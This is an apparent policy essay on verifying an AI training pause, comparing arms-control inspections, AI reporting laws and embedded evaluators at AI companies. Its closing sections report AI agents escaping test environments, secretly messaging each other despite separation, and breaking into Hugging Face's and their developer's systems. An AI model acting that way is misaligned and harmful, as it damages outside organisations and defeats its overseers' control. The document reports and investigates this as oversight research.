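The Chemical Manufacturers Association, then the main American trade body, helped work out the inspection rules and supported ratification in 1997 for several reasons. Its members didn't want the public to associate them with poison gas. They also had some idea of what an inspector would learn, because governments had run trial inspections before the treaty was finished. American exporters would also have lost sales if the United States had stayed out, because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members.

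It probably helped that a chemical company's valuable secrets are often things like catalysts, temperatures and yields, which an inspector looking for nerve agent usually doesn't need to know.

Congress still added its own protections. Under the American implementing law, inspectors can't take samples out of the country for analysis, and the president can refuse a challenge inspection that may threaten national security. Arms-control specialists objected that other countries could copy these exemptions.

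### The inspection nobody requests

No member had requested a challenge inspection since the convention came into force, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Inspectors still practise for one, and in May 2025 thirteen of them trained with live chemical agents in Slovakia. But 51 members hadn't told the OPCW which entry points its inspectors should use. The confidentiality rules have been used on routine visits for decades, but nobody has tried managed access on a government that was accused of cheating and wanted to hide something.

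An opportunity for a challenge inspection came in 2026. In July, the United States demanded immediate and unrestricted access for inspectors in Sudan, having concluded that the Sudanese army had used chemical weapons in 2024, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). Sudan's military-backed authorities deny it. By November, some OPCW members had formally asked for clarification and the OPCW had offered to help Sudan carry out its own investigation, according to The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026). None of these steps amounted to a challenge inspection. The OPCW's director-general said that nobody had yet given her staff detailed information.

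States' reluctance to request challenge inspections more likely comes from the risk to their own secrets than from the voting rules. The accuser has to hand over the information behind its suspicion, which might expose an informant or reveal how good its satellites are. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim to have been cleared. The accused could also demand an inspection in return. The voting rules make an inspection hard to block, since it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council votes to stop it within twelve hours. Under the draft AI treaty, by contrast, the council would have to approve each inspection unanimously.

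An AI pause would have the same problem. If an intercepted phone call led American intelligence to suspect that China was hiding a data centre, the United States might prefer to keep the interception secret so that it could continue listening.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, routine visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The draft included confidentiality rules much like those for chemical weapons. At one stage, only about ten passages in those rules were still in dispute.

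In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft. He said it would do little to catch or deter cheats, would put national security and companies' confidential information at risk, and could weaken export controls. The negotiations collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectors.

American drug companies had lobbied against routine visits, and especially against letting inspectors take samples. They had more to fear from sampling than chemical companies did. A chemical sample may reveal what a plant makes, but a competitor still has to work out how to make it. A thief who gets a few cells of a carefully bred production strain, which may be the company's most valuable asset, can grow as many more as they want.

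Company secrets probably don't fully explain the decision, since European governments with large drug industries wanted to keep negotiating. The United States also had government secrets to protect. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, including a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant built from commercial equipment to see how easily someone could make biological weapons. The government said the projects were defensive and legal, but foreign inspectors might have disagreed. They might also have learned which attacks the United States couldn't yet defend against.

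There are at least two other explanations. One is that the Bush administration disliked multilateral treaties, since it rejected the Kyoto climate agreement the same year. The other is that the protocol really would have been ineffective. A laboratory can use the same fermenter for vaccine and for anthrax, and clean it before inspectors arrive. The host would also have had the final say over access on routine visits. Some critics found it odd that the United States complained about weak inspections after its own negotiators had spent years weakening them, partly to satisfy industry.

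I find it hard to separate these explanations, and they don't exclude each other.

Whatever the main reason, the draft faced the trade-off between transparency and security. Its inspections were too weak to convince the sceptics but still too intrusive for the drug companies.

### Counting warheads under covers

Nuclear weapon designs are more sensitive than almost any company secret, but American and Russian inspectors regularly stood close to each other's warheads. New START, a treaty that took effect in 2011, limited how many long-range nuclear weapons each country could deploy. Because one missile can carry several warheads, satellites can't count them all, so inspectors had to visit the bases.

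*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how an inspector could count the objects inside a missile's front end without seeing their technical characteristics. The inspector would choose a missile, and the host would drape soft covers over the objects before opening the front end. If the host had declared three warheads but the inspector counted four covered shapes, the host would have to explain the difference.

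Inspectors can't tell whether a covered object is really a warhead, so New START treated each object as a warhead unless the host showed otherwise. If the host said that an object wasn't nuclear, inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. The host gained nothing from presenting a dummy as a warhead, because the dummy would count towards its limit. Similarly, the draft AI treaty requires chips to stay off unless the operator can show that their work is permitted.

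The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and politics kept them from resuming. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Neither side had publicly shown that the other had used the inspections to steal a warhead design.

### Checking a warhead without learning its design

A treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads would create the opposite incentive. A country might hand over a fake warhead and keep the real one, so inspectors would need evidence that the object was genuine. Measuring its radiation could provide this, but a detailed measurement would also reveal a lot about the warhead's design.

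An information barrier is a device that takes a sensitive measurement and shows the inspector only an agreed answer. A detector might measure an object's radiation while a computer checks whether the object contains enough plutonium of the right kind. The inspector sees only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype.

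The host worries that the box secretly stores the measurement, and the inspector worries that a hidden switch turns the light green. They can build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose one to use and another to take apart. But the host won't let the inspector take home the box that measured the warhead if it might still hold classified data.

*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to avoid recording the secret. The inspector needs a template, which is a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because she picked it at random from a deployed missile. The host then has to show that another warhead matches the template.

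The test sends neutrons through each object towards a grid of detectors, which count those that get through. Normally, this would produce something like an X-ray picture of the design. To prevent that, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count before the test. If n neutrons should get through the template at a certain point, and both sides have agreed on a total of N, the starting count is N − n. The final reading is then

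(N − n) + n = N

at every point on the grid. The picture of a genuine warhead is therefore blank, apart from random variation.

Suppose N is 1,000. At a point where the template lets 300 neutrons through, the host loads 700, and where it lets 700 through, the host loads 300. Both detectors read about 1,000, so the inspector can't tell which part of the warhead was denser. If a fake lets 400 neutrons through at the first point, the reading is about 1,100. The random variation is only about 32, the square root of 1,000, so the inspector would notice a difference of 100.

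The host could try to cheat by loading the detectors to match a fake warhead. To prevent this, it must prepare two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses which set to use on the template and which on the other warhead. If the host has adjusted one set to suit the fake, she has an even chance of using that set on the template, where the picture won't be blank and the cheating will show. As in the game with the coloured balls, the host's chance of fooling her every time shrinks with each repeat, to one in 32 after five.

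The 2014 paper relied on computer simulations. Two years later, Philippe and colleagues, including Glaser and Goldston, demonstrated the method by comparing patterns of metal cubes. This is good evidence that the physics works, but no country has used the method to verify a treaty. An honest host would also have to position a genuine warhead precisely, because if it were slightly out of place, the picture would no longer be blank and could reveal part of the design.

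### Espionage through the Iraq inspections

These protections limit what an honest inspector can learn. In Iraq, an intelligence service used the inspections for its own purposes.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM borrowed most of its experts from governments, which often kept paying them. It also depended on governments for intelligence. When Iraq kept hiding things, UNSCOM set up its own eavesdropping operation, with American, British and Israeli help, to listen to the units it suspected of moving evidence around.

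In January 1999, American officials told reporters that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. In March, the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had also hidden equipment in the radio system that carried pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and used it to intercept Iraqi military communications without UNSCOM's knowledge. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, denied that his inspectors were spies. Much of the public evidence comes from unnamed officials and former inspectors, but they agree that the United States collected intelligence for itself through the inspections.

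It is less clear how the United States used the information. In December 1998, American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days. The targets included security units that protected Saddam Hussein, some of which UNSCOM had studied because it suspected them of hiding weapons. The military analyst William Arkin argued that the choice of targets reflected what inspectors had learned. The United States had other sources, so his argument is plausible but unproven.

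UNSCOM never returned to Iraq, and the Security Council replaced it with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to the inspectors. That arrangement removes the most obvious conflict of interest, although an intelligence service can still recruit a UN employee.

Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991, yet it blocked inspectors from presidential sites and security offices. This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that Iraq feared how the United States would use the results. Inspecting those places could have revealed how to attack or overthrow the government, and by 1998 overthrowing Saddam was official American policy.

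The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have some. This could explain Iraq's obstruction instead of, or as well as, a fear of spying. The reports of spying came too late to explain the obstruction in the early 1990s, but they suggest that Iraq's fear was reasonable.

Before the Gulf War, the IAEA checked the nuclear sites that Iraq declared but missed a secret weapons programme in buildings next door. Baker writes that governments responded by strengthening the agency's powers to look for undeclared sites. The earlier powers were weak partly because governments had considered broader access politically unacceptable.

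### How far the comparison with AI goes

Parts of an AI pause closely resemble arms control. An inspector could count covered racks of chips almost as easily as warheads. Governments have also disclosed the locations of very sensitive sites. Baker points out that nearly all countries told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

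However, under START, an earlier treaty, either side could suspend most of the monitoring in a crisis and disperse its nuclear forces so that they would survive an attack. A country can't disperse a data centre, so a list of data centre locations is more dangerous.

Covers are also much less useful for chips than for warheads when the inspector needs to know what the chips are doing, because the same covered chip could be used to answer customers' questions one day and train a forbidden model the next. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) describes a related problem in telling civilian from military AI. The computing power that a country sets aside for climate modelling could equally run simulations for military planning, and data and algorithms are just as versatile. Hickey still considers computing power the most promising of the three to monitor.

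An information barrier for AI might be a sealed facility that examines confidential records and releases only an agreed answer. But the two sides would have to agree on the question, and developers keep changing how they train models, whereas plutonium's physical properties stay the same. The zero-knowledge warhead test also depends on a template. A warhead design may stay in service for decades, but an AI company may change its software every week, and its customers send different requests every second.

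Model weights also differ from weapons secrets in what a thief can do with a copy. Someone who steals a warhead design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium and a factory, whereas someone who copies a model's weights needs only chips. Copying also leaves the original in place, so watching the exits for missing equipment wouldn't reveal the theft. The chemical convention doesn't let inspectors search people leaving a site, which is sensible when they are looking for tonnes of chemicals but not when the evidence could fit on a drive in someone's pocket. A drug company's production strain is a closer comparison than a warhead because it can also be copied, and inspections that might have exposed such strains never got past negotiations.

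Baker, who later led the RAND paper on verifying AI agreements, is more optimistic. He studied rules for training AI on large numbers of specialised chips, with monitoring built into the chips, and argues that the secrecy problems could be reduced to ones that governments have already managed in nuclear arms control. For instance, governments have let inspectors and cameras near secret centrifuge designs after taking precautions such as escorting the inspectors, checking their equipment and preventing cameras from sending live pictures out of the building. Baker also quotes a 1998 IAEA report saying that nobody had substantiated any unauthorised disclosure of the agency's inspection data since 1970, and that no inspected government had complained of one.

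This is encouraging, though the IAEA was judging its own record and could not have counted any spying it failed to detect. Iran has since accused the agency of leaking information, including about Iranian nuclear scientists.

Baker's argument also depends on someone developing secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing private information, and on governments starting with a limited inspection system that they can expand later. It therefore supports doing this preparation more than letting inspectors into data centres now. The argument also draws on agreements that governments signed. If Coe and Vaynman are right, governments tend to sign only when inspections won't expose too much, so these cases may make the secrecy problem look easier than it is. The biological protocol helps correct for this, because the United States refused it even though its confidentiality rules were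 nearly finished.

Nuclear inspections also took decades to develop. At first they covered only research reactors, then all declared nuclear facilities. They expanded to undeclared facilities in the 1990s, after inspectors had failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. Governments that wanted an AI pause within a year or two would have to develop inspections much faster.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) considers which of the agency's 24 verification tools could be adapted for AI. One is a confidential inventory of a data centre's hardware, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that facilities submit to the IAEA. Krawec rates this as hard to achieve at present because no international body exists to demand the lists or keep them secret. A database of news reports, company announcements, patents and shipping records would be much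 easier, since researchers could start one without anyone's permission. It would expose no information that wasn't already public, but inspectors couldn't use it to find out what a particular chip had recently been used for.

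## Reporting laws in the United States and Europe: what a compute figure gives away

Most arms inspections start with a declaration, and several governments have already required AI companies to report on their training runs, computers or safety tests. None of these laws imposes a pause, but a government that wanted one would probably start with them, because reporting is the least intrusive check and doesn't require anyone to enter a company's buildings. Even so, a rival who saw one number from such a report could work out a lot about the model.

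### The American federal rule

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of reports. Developers of the most powerful models had to describe their training plans, safety tests and measures for protecting model weights. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

In January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the developers it had identified. That September it proposed a rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), that would have made the reports quarterly. A company would have had to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations, which is a hundred times the limit in the draft halt treaty. It would also have had to report any tightly connected cluster that could do more than 10^20 operations a second. BIS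 thought no more than fifteen companies exceeded these thresholds.

Each quarter, a company would have emailed BIS about any such activity planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had thirty days to answer. The email could have been short, but the answers would have covered training plans, safety tests, who held the weights, and how the company guarded them, a detail particularly useful to a thief.

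The Defense Production Act, the law behind the proposal, prohibits the government from publishing such information unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to collect and store it. The act also allows officials to inspect records and premises and take sworn testimony, but the proposal relied on written answers.

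President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the order still showed that a government can run this kind of reporting. But nobody had tested how accurate the reports would be if a company wanted to cheat.

### California and New York

With the federal order gone, the main American reporting duties come from state laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, or have started training one that they intend to take past that point. The count includes any later fine-tuning.

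Developers above the threshold with annual revenue of more than $500 million must publish a safety framework. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. About every three months, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. All developers above the threshold, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents within fifteen days.

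Nobody has to publish a compute figure, but a company that publicly acknowledges that the law applies to one of its models reveals that the model has passed 10^26 operations or soon will.

Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The confidential reports are exempt from public-records requests, and only staff who need to know may see the summaries about internal use. Officials can forward incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets. Each transfer still creates another copy that someone could steal.

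New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. While the bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state laws, described it as similar to California's SB 53. Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought the two laws closer, though New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires much more detail. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Under an annex to the Act, the documentation must include the model's design and number of parameters, the amount and origin of its training data, the training methods, the number of training operations, the training time and the energy used. A model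 trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", which brings further duties.

Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, except where EU trade-secret law permits disclosure, for example to expose wrongdoing in the public interest. Officials may request only the information that is strictly necessary, and they must delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission may also share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. Companies submit their documents through a secure platform called EU SEND.

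The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In the first, the Commission asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models already on the market. It sent the second to more than thirty companies that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

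Mondaq dates these requests to 29 August and calls them legally binding, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August and says they were titled "Simple request for information". The earlier date is more likely, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The companies' obligation to reply is less clear. The Commission can send either a simple request or one backed by a formal decision. According to Mondaq, nobody has to answer a simple request about an AI system, but a developer of a general-purpose model can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for ignoring a request.

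The leading developers did answer, but on 6 November the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments over the summer and broken into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which of them had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying that companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, so they can file incomplete reports even in good faith.

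Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains. A Commission official has argued that the Act can still apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the European market. When that article was published, the Commission had found no breach. The exemption would be a serious gap for a pause, because a forbidden training run takes place before there is a model to sell.

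Reporting to the EU's AI Office is also the closest existing parallel to reporting under a treaty, since the office is a foreign regulator for American and Chinese developers. The parallel is loose because the EU is not trying to overtake the United States in AI the way China is.

### From one number to a model

The following calculation uses invented figures to show how much a rival could infer from a report. It relies on a common rule of thumb:

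training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A parameter is one of the numbers that make up the model weights, and a token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to produce the model's output and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the rule counts only these active parameters.

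Suppose a company reports a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, and a former employee lets slip that it used 50 trillion tokens. A rival can then work out the model's size:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (6 × 5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.7 × 10^12

The model has about 1.7 trillion active parameters. From this, the rival can estimate the computing cost of each answer, and therefore roughly how far the company could cut its prices before losing money. The rival also learns that the company used about thirty training tokens per active parameter. Finding a good ratio takes expensive experiments, some of which the rival can now skip.

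Suppose the rival also knows, perhaps from a planning application, that the company's data centre draws 100 megawatts. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site holds about 71,000 chips. At 10^15 operations a second each and 40% utilisation, the chips would take about 200 days to finish the run. If the rival knows when the run started, it can guess when the model will come out.

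These estimates are rough. The run takes about 270 days at 30% utilisation and about 160 at 50%. The reported total may also include work that the rule doesn't describe well, such as the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that SB 53 counts. If these took up a third of the total, the same calculation would give 1.1 trillion active parameters instead of 1.7 trillion. An estimate that is wrong by half can still be useful to a competitor who had no estimate before.

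The EU's technical file lists a model's parameters, data, operations and training time, so an official who has it wouldn't have to infer anything. The summary that companies publish is much vaguer. The Commission's template lets them give the amount of text in very wide bands, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens". From that band and a report of 5 × 10^26 operations, a rival could infer only that the model had fewer than about 8 trillion active parameters.

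### Reporting less

Companies could reveal less by reporting a wide range, reporting only whether they had passed a threshold, or reporting exact figures after a delay. The table continues the example, again assuming the rival knows the number of tokens.

| What the company reports | What the rival can work out | What the verifier loses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 operations | About 1.7 trillion active parameters | Nothing, if the figure is true |
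| Between 10^26 and 10^27 | Between 0.33 and 3.3 trillion | The ability to check whether declared work accounts for the chips' capacity |
| More than 10^26 | At least 0.33 trillion | The same, and any idea of how far the run went past the threshold |
| 5 × 10^26, a year late | About 1.7 trillion, when the model may be out of date | The chance to stop a forbidden run |

The loss in the second row could be large. Over ninety days, the 71,000 chips could do about 2.2 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation. If the operator reports permitted jobs totalling 2.1 × 10^26, only about 5% of the capacity is unexplained. If it reports only a range, "between 10^26 and 10^27", the true total could be as low as 10^26, which leaves up to 1.2 × 10^26 operations unexplained. That is enough for a training run above California's threshold, or for about 120 runs at the draft treaty's limit.

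Delay can be just as harmful. The site could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about forty days. Under the BIS proposal, an honest company would have announced the run in advance, because notices had to cover the next six months. But if a company hid a run that began on 1 January, the run would finish by about 10 February, and the next notice wasn't due until 15 April.

Coarse reports can also reveal more than intended when they include dates. If the company reports that a run passed 10^26 operations forty days after it started, a rival can divide the operations by the time and, using the same assumptions about chips, estimate that the run used roughly 71,000 of them. A rule that protects the total therefore also has to protect the dates.

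A more basic problem with exact figures is that the company supplies them. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on reported compute, and none had an independent technical way of checking it. In the example, the operator could claim that the chips ran at 30% utilisation instead of 40%. Over ninety days, the difference is about 5.6 × 10^25 operations, enough for 56 runs at the draft treaty's limit.

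A verifier could compare the claim with the site's electricity use. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, think the total energy reaching a data centre would reasonably approximate the computing done there. They warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations, but more detailed power readings reveal more about what the chips are doing. Ansari points out that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

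Some powerful models may never reach a reporting threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes ways to get strong performance with less training, such as building on existing models or letting a model do more computing each time it answers. In one example, a model trained with 10^24 operations matches one trained with 10^26 by doing heavy computing after training. A lower threshold would catch more of these cases, but more companies would have to file reports.

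I think the best compromise is to give the regulator the exact figure promptly, and give the public either a wide band or the exact figure after a year or two. The company could also publish a commitment to the exact figure, which an inspector could check later. This works well when a government pauses its own companies, but it solves much less between rival states, because a rival would be doing the verifying.

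### Who gets to call it a secret

Companies have good reason to worry about the security of their filings. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China broke into the email account of Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary. The following year, her department proposed that AI companies notify it of their plans by email. The department had not yet decided how to collect the detailed answers, so those might have gone through a safer channel, but the initial emails alone would have shown which companies were planning very large training runs.

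No leak of an AI company's filing under these laws appears to have become public. This is weak evidence that the filings are safe, because most of the laws are very new and a competent spy would keep a theft secret.

The fear of public-records requests is less convincing, at least in the United States. SB 53 exempts the confidential reports, and the Defense Production Act would have protected the federal ones. Federal public-records law also generally favours companies. A South Dakota newspaper requested figures showing how much each shop took in food stamps, and in 2019 the Supreme Court let the government withhold them. The court required no proof that publication would cause the retailers substantial competitive harm, because they normally kept the figures private and had given them to the government under an assurance of privacy.

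Critics of trade-secret claims worry instead that companies can hide almost anything behind them. Under SB 53, a developer decides what to redact without needing an official's approval. The developer must keep the full version but doesn't have to send it to anyone. It would also be hard to show that a redaction had removed something required, because the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. By contrast, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 let the attorney general see a company's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required.

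Some evidence from the chemical industry suggests that companies overuse such claims. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that about 95% of the notices companies filed for new chemicals contained information marked confidential. Many of those claims may have been justified, but the Environmental Protection Agency had too few staff to challenge most of them. In 2016 Congress made the agency review more of them, and many now expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again. An AI reporting law could include both rules, probably with a much shorter expiry period, since a training method may be out of date within two years.

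In December 2025 the AI company xAI sued California over a separate law that requires developers to publish information about their training data, arguing that complying would give away trade secrets. The thirty or more companies that hadn't published the EU's summary may have had similar reasons, or may have been late. The European Commission wants these summaries so that authors and other rights holders can see whether a company might have used their work, which is harder when the company conceals its data recipe.

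Under a pause, companies have the strongest case for keeping exact numbers from the public. Competitors can combine those numbers with other leaks, and the public doesn't need a parameter count to know whether a company has stopped training. Companies have a much weaker case for keeping the numbers from the regulator, who needs them to check whether the declared work accounts for the chips. A company would also struggle to justify hiding whether it had broken the limit, since a yes or no reveals almost nothing about its methods. Publishing some information about incidents can also help the regulator, because journalists and outside researchers notice things that companies leave out of their reports, as the Commission found in 2026.

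## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Company reports leave things out, so a government enforcing a pause might also want inspectors inside the company. In the second half of 2026, leading American AI companies began letting outside evaluators, who test models and check safety practices, work in their offices. These evaluators handle many of the secrets that a pause inspector would come across.

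### The promises

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like that of an employee. He also wanted companies, and eventually governments, to coordinate on slowing down.

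Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators in immediately, because it didn't need anyone else's agreement. Amodei's announcement, in The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026), offered them permanent access to check whether the company followed its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he wasn't calling for a halt. But an evaluator who can check how a company trains its models could probably also check whether it has stopped training them.

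OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" the same day, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It encourages companies to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The one-page accord doesn't explain how the reviews should work.

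The companies then had to agree on terms with the evaluators. Unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that Anthropic and OpenAI worried about evaluators taking secrets to rivals. The sources said that as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic seemed to have softened its position by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

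Another source told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. A pause would have the same problem with the size of a training run, which a company may want to keep private but inspectors would need to know.

### What the companies have allowed

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and already had a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

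In October Anthropic gave broader access to six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes Anthropic's terms, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of Apollo's terms.

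| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Anthropic promised permanent access | Four months |
| Access | Company laptops, offices, and internal tools like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Conversations | Employees may talk to METR much as they would to a colleague | OpenAI approves the employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
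| Publication | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

Reports differ on how much METR's researchers can learn at Anthropic. According to Infobae, employees may not share customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture with them. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic may remove the same categories of information from METR's publications. Both could be true, but only the first restriction would prevent an evaluator from leaking a model's design, because she would never have seen it.

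OpenAI's terms drew more criticism. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a researcher complained that the evaluators have no access to Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to more people. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Apollo itself announced the restriction.

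For a pause, the narrow scope of these assessments is a bigger problem than the redactions. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single large training run. It may reveal a lot about how that model behaves, but not whether there is a second run. thezvi points out that none of the four organisations is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An evaluator who could read staff messages and see the chip schedule would be much more likely to hear about a forbidden project, but she would also see many more secrets.

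Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a more focused approach, in which evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims. A company under a pause could claim that none of its clusters had trained a model since a certain date. The evaluator would need chip schedules and logs to test this, but might not need to know the company's training methods.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

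METR had already completed one inquiry at OpenAI before the September promises. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking exercises and meant to keep them apart from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the attack and the access the three investigators had. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety non-profit.

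The evaluators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data. On the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 from a broader search. They also couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models and analyse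 the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions. It left out similar behaviour earlier in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

The investigators could describe the broad scope and terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report contained more than a hundred passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish thirty. It also replaced part of one agent's name to protect intellectual property. The investigators could say whether the redactions mattered, and they wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

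They also admitted that their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stood by their findings. The report is good evidence of what the agents did during the attack, but it contains much less information about OpenAI's conduct, which was mostly out of scope.

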